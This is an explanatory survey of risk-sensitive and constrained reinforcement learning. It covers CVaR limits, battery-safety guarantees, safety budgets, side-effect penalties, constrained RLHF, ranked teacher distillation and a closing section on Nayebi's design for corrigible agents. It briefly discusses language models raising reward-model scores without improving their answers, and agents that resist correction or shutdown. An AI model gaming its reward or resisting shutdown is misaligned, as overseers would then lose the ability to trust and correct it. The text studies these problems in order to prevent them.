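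*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) starts with a small example in which an agent keeps its average cost within a limit but exceeds that limit in most episodes. The agent can move or stay at each of two steps. Each move has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit on the cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but it exceeds 1.95 in 81% of episodes. An agent with an average cost of exactly 1.95 has to move twice, and so exceed the limit, in at least 95% of episodes.

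Their algorithm trains one network to estimate the mean of the future cost and another to estimate its variance. It assumes the cost follows a normal distribution, so the CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is about 0.2 for the worst 90% of outcomes, 0.8 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst tenth. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit on the CVaR instead of the average cost.

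They tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that steers to a goal past hazardous areas, with a cost of 1 for each step spent in one. The limit was 15. These are the results over 300 test episodes:

| What the limit of 15 applies to | Average cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| The average | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| The worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
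| The worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| The worst tenth | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its average cost met the limit, but its 30 worst episodes had more than twice the cost of the worst episodes of an agent with no limit, and they accounted for nearly all of its cost. Each agent had only three training runs, so one bad policy might explain much of this. Limiting the cost of the worst tenth of episodes cut their mean cost to 14.3, but the return fell below zero. The agents with limits on the worst half and the worst 90% also stayed far below their limits, so they were more cautious than the designer had asked.

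It is risky to assume a normal distribution when disasters are rare. Suppose the robot runs flat on one shift in 100 and otherwise uses 20 units. The worst 1% of shifts all use 100 units. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts the mean of the worst 1% at about 42 units, so by this estimate the robot would have more than half its battery left on the shifts when it actually runs flat.

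An agent can also learn without assuming any shape for the distribution. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, run a batch of episodes, sort them by total reward, and weight each episode's contribution to the policy gradient by its rank. CVaR is the special case that counts only the lowest-ranked episodes. With their batches of 30, an agent that maximised the mean of the worst tenth would learn from three episodes and discard the other 27. They tried a milder weighting that uses every episode and gives the worst tenth about 22% of the total weight. In simulated tasks with many obstacles, pessimistic weightings like this could reduce the cost and raise the reward together. They attribute this to better exploration, since the agent keeps working on the situations it handles badly. Sorting the episodes made training 13 to 16% slower.

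### A charge that must never reach zero

An operator may want a guarantee that the robot's battery never runs flat. This can't be guaranteed if the robot follows the same route whatever its charge, because a run of bad luck will eventually empty the battery. The robot has to monitor its charge and turn back while it has enough left to return.

Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model for such problems. Each action uses a fixed, nonnegative amount of a resource, the agent can store only a limited amount, and visiting certain states, called reload states, refills the store completely. The resource must never run out between reloads.

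Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, give an example of an agent that can hold 20 units of charge. From a junction, it can go to a charger for 2 units and come back for 1, or it can try for a target, which takes 5 units and succeeds half the time. After a failure, it needs 3 units to return to the junction. An agent that always goes to the charger is safe but never reaches the target, while one that always tries for the target can run out of charge. The right policy is to try when the charge is at least 10, which covers a failed attempt and the trip to the charger, and otherwise to recharge. An agent following this policy never runs out, and in the long run it reaches the target with probability one. A full charge allows two attempts, so the chance of missing the target on ten charges in a row is about one in a million.

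To find such policies, the algorithm computes the least charge $m(s)$ that is safe in each state:

$$m(s) = \min_a \Big(c(s,a) + \max_{s'} m(s')\Big),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the amount the action uses, the maximum is over all states the action might lead to, and $m$ is 0 in reload states. It then checks whether the agent can get from each reload state to another one (or back to the same one) on a full store. If not, that place is a trap, so the algorithm removes it from the list of reload states and starts again. When nothing more drops out, the remaining values are correct. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model. The policy itself is also compact because it needs only a few switching levels for each state, like the 10 in the example, and a counter for the charge.

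The equation takes the worst outcome at each step, as Heger's rule does, so the designer needs to know which outcomes are possible and how much each action uses, but not the probabilities. A guarantee is available if the agent can get from one usable reload state to the next on a full store, whatever happens, and if it starts with at least $m(s)$. If a traffic jam that uses one unit can repeat without limit, however unlikely that is, no battery is large enough.

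The guarantee reduces performance. Suppose the trip back to the depot usually takes 12 units but can take 30 in the worst traffic. The robot has to turn back when it has 30 units left, so it usually gets home with 18 units it could have used for deliveries. If the worst traffic comes once in ten years, an operator with a rescue van would probably prefer a small risk of the robot running out on the way back.

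### Learning with a safety budget

The algorithm for consumption processes needs a model of the environment. Sootla and colleagues apply the same idea to learning, without reload states. The designer sets a safety budget $d$, and every step has a nonnegative safety cost $\ell$. The remaining budget $z$ becomes part of the state and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \ell(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_\ell}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

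Dividing by the discount factor $\gamma_\ell$ accounts for later costs counting less. In the experiments $\gamma_\ell$ is 1, so $z$ is what is left. The agent incurs the task's ordinary cost at each step while $z$ is at least 0, and a large fixed cost $n$ instead once $z$ is negative.

Because the state includes the budget, the Bellman equation holds again, and the designer can use any standard learning algorithm. If $n$ is infinite, a policy with a finite expected cost must stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best such policy also solves the problem that includes the guarantee. But if every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, they all have infinite expected cost, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

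In practice $n$ is finite, so it acts as a weight. With $n = 200$, the value used in the main tests, saving one unit of task cost on the last step is worth a risk of up to about 0.5% of exceeding the budget. Raising $n$ to 10,000 or more led to more violations, probably because such large numbers disrupted training.

On a pendulum swing-up task, the agents with a budget in their state stayed within it in every test run, while agents with a limit on the average sometimes exceeded it. Each policy had 100 test runs, so a policy with no violations could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%. On a harder navigation task, a few runs did exceed the budget. Most of the other runs earned as much reward as those of an agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier, but in a few the agent sacrificed the task to stay safe, which lowered the average. An agent that limited the CVaR of the worst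 1% still had a considerable number of violations.

With two linked pendulums, the agents with a limit on the average satisfied it overall by being careful from some starting positions and reckless from others. Only the starting position was random. The agent with the budget had to stay within it from every start. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty, the agent couldn't see how much budget remained. It became too cautious, left much of the budget unused, and did worse at the task.

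An operator can also change the budget after training, since it is the starting value of $z$. An agent trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than one trained only on 60. The method doesn't prevent violations during training. Sootla and colleagues did not study tasks with several budgets at once, and their tests used episodes of limited length. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) studies state augmentation for constrained tasks that never end.

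### Which failures each measure misses

The table compares four robots by their final charge. For the standard deviation and the chance of running flat, lower is better.

| Measure | 80 or flat, equally often | 100 or 20, equally often | 80, but flat once in 100 shifts | Always 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 60 | 79.2 | 5 |
| Chance of running flat | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Worst case | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
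| Standard deviation | 40 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = -0.05$ | 13.5 | 33.5 | 71.4 | 5 |
| Weighted surprises, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 20 | 40 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0 | 20 | 72 | 5 |

The robot that fails half the time passes a threshold of 10 on the mean. It also passes the same threshold on exponential utility or weighted surprises, so a designer who uses either has to choose a higher threshold or a harsher setting. A threshold on the mean of the worst tenth can rule out this robot, but that mean hardly reflects the third robot's risk of running flat, because nine good shifts in the tail outweigh each flat one. The worst case reflects every possible failure, but it is the same whether the risk is 1% or 50%. The standard deviation is the same for the first two robots and lowest for the robot that always comes home nearly empty.

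If a flat battery is the only harm, the chance of running flat is the measure to limit. The mean of the worst tenth of outcomes is more useful when the size of a failure matters, as with the cost of repairs after a collision. All of these measures cover only what is counted in the return, which is why caution about the return didn't help on the feed tank.

### Risk as the first of several ranked objectives

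The choice of measure also affects which policies are left for lower-ranked objectives to decide between. Suppose policies A, B and C all end at 80 when the battery lasts. If the mean of the worst tenth ranks first, they score 72, 48 and 0. With a threshold of 40, A and B pass, and the robot follows B because it does better on parcels. If the worst case ranks first, all three policies tie at 0 because each has some chance of a flat battery. The robot then follows C, which does best on parcels but is the most dangerous of the three, even though the worst case sounds like the safest measure.

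*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) ranks a risk measure above an ordinary cost for an agent that has to reach a goal. The first objective is to minimise the expected value of the highest single-step cost, such as the risk to a robot of squeezing through the narrowest gap on its route. The second is to minimise the total cost, such as travel time.

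The ordinary Bellman equation doesn't work for a maximum. Suppose the next step costs 50 and the worst step after that costs 20 or 90 with equal probability. The highest cost is then 50 or 90, which averages 70. An agent that knows only the average of the later costs, 55, would compare it with 50 and arrive at 55. The state therefore has to include the highest cost so far, $\lambda$:

$$J(s,\lambda) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\; J\big(s', \max(\lambda,\, c(s,a,s'))\big), \qquad J(\text{goal},\lambda) = \lambda.$$

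Once the agent has taken a step with a cost of 30, further steps with costs of 30 or less do not affect the first objective. Many actions then tie exactly, so the second objective influences the agent's choices even under a strict ranking. The drawback is that the agent may keep taking low-cost steps forever to avoid a high-cost one near the goal, much as the agent in the maze kept bumping into the wall. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by including the number of remaining steps in the state and applying a large penalty if time runs out.

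Their algorithm otherwise works like the lexicographic value iteration of Wray and colleagues, and it keeps $\lambda$ in the state for the summed cost too. The mission can also require an order, such as visiting one place before another. The algorithm translates these rules into a small state machine that records which parts of the mission are complete, and adds this record to the state.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid where two gateways connect the left side to the right. An ordinary step costs 20, one gateway costs 90 and the other costs 30. From an interior square, a move goes where the agent intended with probability 0.7. With a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of a million for running out of time, the agent took the gateway that costs 30. In the run they print, it enters that square five times, and only the first visit raises the highest cost. In a second test with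 an ordered mission and the summed cost as the second objective, the agent took the same gateway. They give one sample run for each test and no figures for other methods, so the experiments show that the algorithm works as intended but not how much it improves on other methods.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the method with systems in which a single hazardous step is unacceptable. But the agent minimises an average of the highest cost, so it will still accept a small chance of a very bad step. Suppose one route always has a highest cost of 40, and another has a highest cost of 30 nine times out of ten and 90 otherwise. The averages are 40 and 36, so the agent takes the second route. A designer who can't accept a cost of 90 has to forbid such steps outright. A threshold for minor risks would be easy to add by starting $\lambda$ at the threshold instead of at zero. Steps below the threshold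 would then have no effect on the first objective, and the agent could choose among them by travel time.

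## Ranked objectives for limiting side effects and training language models

A designer can only rank objectives they have thought of. A delivery robot may keep its battery charged and deliver every parcel on time, yet knock over bicycles because no reward signal covers them. Harm that the reward leaves out is called a side effect. One remedy is to add a general objective of changing the agent's surroundings as little as possible, and to rank it above the task.

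### Limiting impact before doing the task

Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed a framework for limiting side effects in *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (2018). The agent has one utility for its task and at least one more for safety. The safety utilities rank first, each with a threshold. Without thresholds, an agent that put minimal impact first would do nothing, because nearly every action changes something.

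The 2018 paper argues for this design, and *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) tests it by training agents in small simulated worlds with a deliberately incomplete task reward. A separate performance score, which the agents never saw, measured what the designer wanted. In one world the agent could push a box into a corner and never get it out, and in another it could leave doors open behind it.

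Two further worlds involved carrying bottles. The Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles*, a public version of these worlds, has five positions in a row, and the agent can move left, move right or pick up a bottle. It can carry two bottles at once but may drop one on the way. In one of the two worlds the agent can pick up a dropped bottle, and in the other the bottle breaks.

To measure impact, Vamplew and colleagues use a potential, which is a number assigned to each state. Let $\Phi(s)$ be minus the distance between state $s$ and the starting state, such as minus the number of bottles on the floor. Leaving out discounting, the impact reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

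$$r_{\text{impact}} = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a reward of −1 for dropping a bottle and +1 for picking it up again. Over an episode the intermediate rewards cancel, so the total is minus the number of bottles on the floor at the end. The agent therefore has a reason to clean up after itself, but it gains nothing by dropping a bottle just to pick it up again.

The agent also doesn't need a running total of past rewards, which threshold Q-learning lacks, because it can infer the total from the bottles on the floor. Vamplew and colleagues list this simpler state space as one benefit of their measure. Being able to infer the total doesn't help with a threshold on the average over many episodes.

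An agent that is judged against the starting state may earn reward by undoing other people's actions, for example by taking back a bottle that a customer has removed from the shelf. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that penalties for side effects can create such incentives, including an incentive to prevent irreversible actions by other agents. They instead compare the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and they penalise the agent for making other states harder to reach.

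### Ranking compared with a weighted penalty

Most work on side effects subtracts a weighted impact penalty from the task reward, as Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert point out on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The 2021 experiments by Vamplew and colleagues don't settle whether ranking is better, because they compared several ranked agents with ordinary single-objective Q-learning. They report benefits from the potential-based measure, but this comparison mostly shows the value of having an impact objective at all.

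A weighted penalty can also work in a world this simple. Suppose the agent has to deliver two breakable bottles. Picking one up takes one step and crossing the row takes four, so carrying them one at a time takes 14 steps. Carrying both together takes six, but the agent has a 10% chance of dropping one at each of the three middle positions. The chance of a breakage is then 27%, and replacing the broken bottle takes nine more steps, so the average is 8.4 steps. An agent that considers only time will carry both together. A penalty of more than about 20 steps per broken bottle makes it carry them one at a time, and so does a threshold that allows an average of at most 0.1 broken bottles.

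Vamplew and colleagues describe a previously unreported problem: the ranked agents had trouble with noisy value estimates. Ding and colleagues later measured this problem in Space Traders. In the bottle example, carrying both breaks 0.27 bottles on average. With a step size of 0.1, the agent's running estimate of this average fluctuates by about 0.1 in either direction, so a series of lucky crossings can bring it below the limit of 0.1 and lead the agent to treat carrying both as safe.

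*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) studies an approach between ranking and weighting. It uses the bottle worlds to examine scores that give extra weight to whichever objective is doing worst. These scores have no sharp threshold that noise could push an action across, but they also give no objective absolute priority.

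### Limits on reward scores for language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. To train the model on reward scores, an engineer has it write several answers to a prompt, scores them with a program or another model, and adjusts the model being trained so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more probable.

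The scores often come from reward models, networks trained to predict human judgements. In 2023, two papers put limits on these scores, using Lagrange multipliers instead of a ranking. In *Safe RLHF*, Josef Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. This separates the two goals, but the limit applies to an average, so if a positive score means harm, nine answers that score −1 can offset one that scores +9.

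Ted Moskovitz and colleagues had a different reason for setting limits. A reward model is only an approximation, and beyond some level a language model can raise its score without improving its answers, or while making them worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, they look for this level for each reward model and use constraints to hold the score near it. Like the cut-off on the ass's food, this prevents the agent from pursuing an objective further than is useful. Unlike surplus food, though, an excessive reward score can be harmful rather than just unnecessary.

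In their dialogue experiments, the reward models' scores were correlated, so the right level for one model depended on the others. The designer therefore can't set each level separately. Finding the levels also requires an independent measure of quality, and the results can be no better than that measure.

Later work uses gates to give some rewards priority. According to *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026), SCOPE-RL rewards good mathematical reasoning only if the final answer is correct. SpatialThinker uses ranked gates to train models that work with both images and text. Such gates prevent good style from making up for a wrong answer, but the rewards that pass are still combined into a single number.

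### Ranking the teachers

Jang and colleagues use the ranking to choose a teacher rather than to build a reward. They train several copies of a language model with reinforcement learning, each for a different objective. These specialists then teach another copy, the student, by on-policy distillation. The student generates an answer, a specialist computes its own probabilities for every token in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

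With correctness first, reasoning quality second and conciseness third, one training step works as follows:

1. The student writes eight answers to each of 64 mathematical problems.
2. For each answer, the algorithm goes down the ranking until it finds an objective that the answer fails. A wrong answer fails on correctness. On a continuous score, an answer fails if it does worse than the average of the eight answers to the same problem.
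3. The specialist for that objective becomes the teacher for that answer.
4. If the answer fails on nothing, the student serves as its own teacher, so that training doesn't disturb a good answer.

A wrong answer therefore goes to the specialist for correctness regardless of its length. Correctness needs a fixed standard because if all eight answers were wrong, none would be below average. The standard for continuous scores changes as the student improves, so unlike the thresholds in earlier sections, it doesn't represent a level that is good enough.

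If $p_0$ gives the student's token probabilities before the update and $p_m$ gives the chosen specialist's, the target $q$ satisfies

$$\log q = 0.1 \log p_0 + 0.9 \log p_m + \text{constant}.$$

The chosen teacher can still conflict with higher-ranked objectives. For example, at some point in a correct answer, the conciseness specialist may make stopping more likely while the reasoning specialist makes checking the result more likely. For each specialist, the algorithm calculates the correction $\log p_m - \log p_0$ for every possible token and subtracts the average. If the chosen teacher's correction points against that of a higher-ranked specialist, the algorithm removes the opposing part. This is similar to gradient projection, but it takes less computation because it uses token probabilities instead of parameter gradients.

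The method is approximate. Its test for conflict gives improbable tokens the same weight as probable ones, although they affect the actual update less. The algorithm also goes through the higher-ranked specialists only once, so removing one conflict may bring back another. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic and don't claim that it finds the best policy under the ranking.

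### Results on competition mathematics

The model has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It is an internal predecessor of North Mini Code, a model from Cohere. Jang and colleagues tested it on three mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025, with 50 answers per problem. Another language model judged the quality of the reasoning.

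They compared the method with three alternatives. Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of the specialists. GDPO puts each reward on a common scale and trains on a weighted sum. The third, a gated reward, gives nothing for a wrong answer and a weighted sum for a correct one. In the table, 0 is the starting model's performance on an objective and 100 is that of the best specialist:

| Method, with two specialists | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
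|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups, equal weights | 61 | 62 | 67 |
| Rewarded Soups, 2:1 for correctness | 73 | 84 | 44 |
| Gated reward | 70 | 40 | 49 |
| GDPO, equal weights | −458 | −154 | 356 |
| GDPO, 25 times the weight on correctness | −32 | −2 | 91 |
| Ranked teachers | 103 | 103 | 47 |
| Specialist for correctness and reasoning | 100 | 100 | 39 |

With equal weights, GDPO training cut the model's average answer length from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, but accuracy also fell from 71% to 56%. Raising the weight on correctness to 5 brought accuracy to 61%, and a weight of 25 brought it to 70%. Accuracy was still rising at the largest weight tried, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a larger weight would work. GDPO training also rewarded conciseness in wrong answers, while the conciseness specialist's training rewarded it only in correct ones.

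The gated reward is therefore a fairer comparison. The ranked method beat it by 33 points on the table's accuracy scale, but 100 points on that scale equal only 3.3 percentage points. In actual accuracy, the ranked method reached 74.5% and the gated reward 73.4%, a difference of about one answer in 90. When Jang and colleagues repeated the ranked training with three random seeds, the accuracy scores on the table's scale were 89, 103 and 120. They trained each of the other methods only once.

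The student also learned very little directly from the conciseness specialist. Only 0.6% of answers, about three of the 512 in each step, had a higher-ranked specialist to protect. With two specialists, these are exactly the answers that go to the conciseness specialist. Hardly any answers seem to have passed the test for reasoning quality, probably because the judge was strict. It was instructed to expect flaws in most correct solutions. The other specialist had already achieved 39% of the possible gain in conciseness, so the student probably got most of its 47% by imitating that specialist.

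### Four specialists

With four specialists, the ranking was accuracy, correct reasoning, verification, efficiency and conciseness. One specialist taught the first two objectives. These are the actual scores, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| Gated reward | 73.4 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 68.6 | 79.9 |
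| Ranked teachers | 74.8 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Specialist for correct reasoning | 75.2 | 81.2 | 66.1 | 63.0 | 79.2 |
| Specialist for verification | 74.3 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 56.1 | 76.0 |

The ranked method did better than the gated reward on the top two objectives, as intended, but it didn't improve verification or efficiency. The specialists for the three lower objectives taught only about 14% of the answers. Jang and colleagues recognise that strict ranking can leave later specialists with too few answers to teach, and they suggest giving each a minimum share.

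They list the specialists only for reference, because the aim is to combine several abilities in one model. Under their ranking, though, a single specialist is the better choice. In a strict comparison, the specialist for correct reasoning comes first with 75.2% accuracy, although its lead over the combined model is within the sampling error. If accuracies within one percentage point count as tied, the verification specialist comes first because it scores highest on correct reasoning. Preferring the combined model for its shorter answers trades a higher objective for a lower one, which the ranking was meant to prevent.

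The experiment gives better evidence for the two parts of the method. On the scale from 0 to 100, assigning teachers at random gave an accuracy of −54, assigning them by the ranking gave 54, and adding the projection gave 91. If these runs vary as much as the three repeated ones did, chance could explain part of the increase from 54 to 91 but is unlikely to explain the increase from −54 to 54. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, with one company's unreleased model and training data.

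### A reward that reverses its own ranking

*EvoIdeator* (2026) also calls its rewards lexicographic, but they don't follow a lexicographic order. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write research proposals. Another model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as good writing and the right length. If a proposal meets $P$ primary and $S$ secondary items, the printed reward is

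$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4,\\ P+S & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A proposal that meets four primary items and all four secondary ones gets a reward of 4, while one that meets only three primary items and all four secondary ones gets $3+4=7$. The second proposal gets a higher reward even though it meets fewer primary items and no more secondary ones. Neither Pareto dominance nor any ranking that puts the primary items first would place it higher.

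The highest possible reward is 7, which a proposal earns by meeting exactly three primary items and all the secondary ones. A perfect proposal earns 5. A proposal that meets no primary items can earn 4, the same as one that meets four.

This doesn't look like a misprint, because the paper's explanation matches the formula. According to the paper, the reward counts only primary items once nearly all of them are met, so that secondary ones don't dilute the signal. But a proposal then loses its secondary points just as it improves. The weighted sum $5P+S$ would give the intended order by number of items, because one more primary item is worth 5 points and all the secondary items together are worth 4. The first proposal would score 24 and the second 19. Swapping the two cases would also help, since secondary items would then count only after the proposal had met four primary ones.

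After one round of feedback, the trained model's proposals met an average of 3.2 primary items on 96 test questions, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model with the same kind of feedback. A language model scored the proposals, and no human experts checked the results. Training raised the innovation score from 0.41 to 0.47, and only the length score fell, from 0.33 to 0.18. *EvoIdeator* nonetheless attributes weaker scores on both innovation and length to the priority of the primary items.

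The flaw in the reward may have had little effect because few proposals met four or more primary items. First drafts from the trained model met only about 1.5 of them on average. If the judge used in training was similarly strict, most proposals earned the plain sum of all nine items. In that case, the experiment mainly shows that training on an equally weighted checklist works, and provides little evidence about ranking.

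### A strict ranking for agents that accept correction

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a strict ranking for a much more demanding purpose. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off, even if this prevents it from finishing its task. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities, in this order:

1. Deferring to human instructions.
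2. Keeping the off switch accessible.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Having little impact on its surroundings.
5. Doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum whose weights are far enough apart to enforce the ranking. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simple game where a person can switch it off and neither has full information. A second theorem covers tasks with many steps and agents that create other agents. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent violates a safety property when there are small errors in its learned utilities and planning.

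These results are theorems about a proposed design, not measurements of a trained system. They assume that the utilities are bounded and that the agent has learned them accurately. Someone still has to define deference or truthfulness so that a high score means what the designer intended, because ranking an objective first doesn't correct a bad definition of it.

Large weights also magnify small errors. Suppose there are five utilities, each between 0 and 1, and the designer wants a difference of at least 0.1 in any of them to outweigh everything ranked below it. If the task is ranked last, the weights from lowest rank to highest could be 1, 11, 121, 1,331 and 14,641. An error of 0.0001 in the top utility then changes the total by about 1.5, which is more than the task's maximum contribution of 1. Comparing the utilities one at a time in ranked order, and ignoring small differences, would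 avoid this.

The guarantee also depends on the agent keeping these utilities and weights. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. A procedure can, however, check whether the agent will do so within a limited number of steps.
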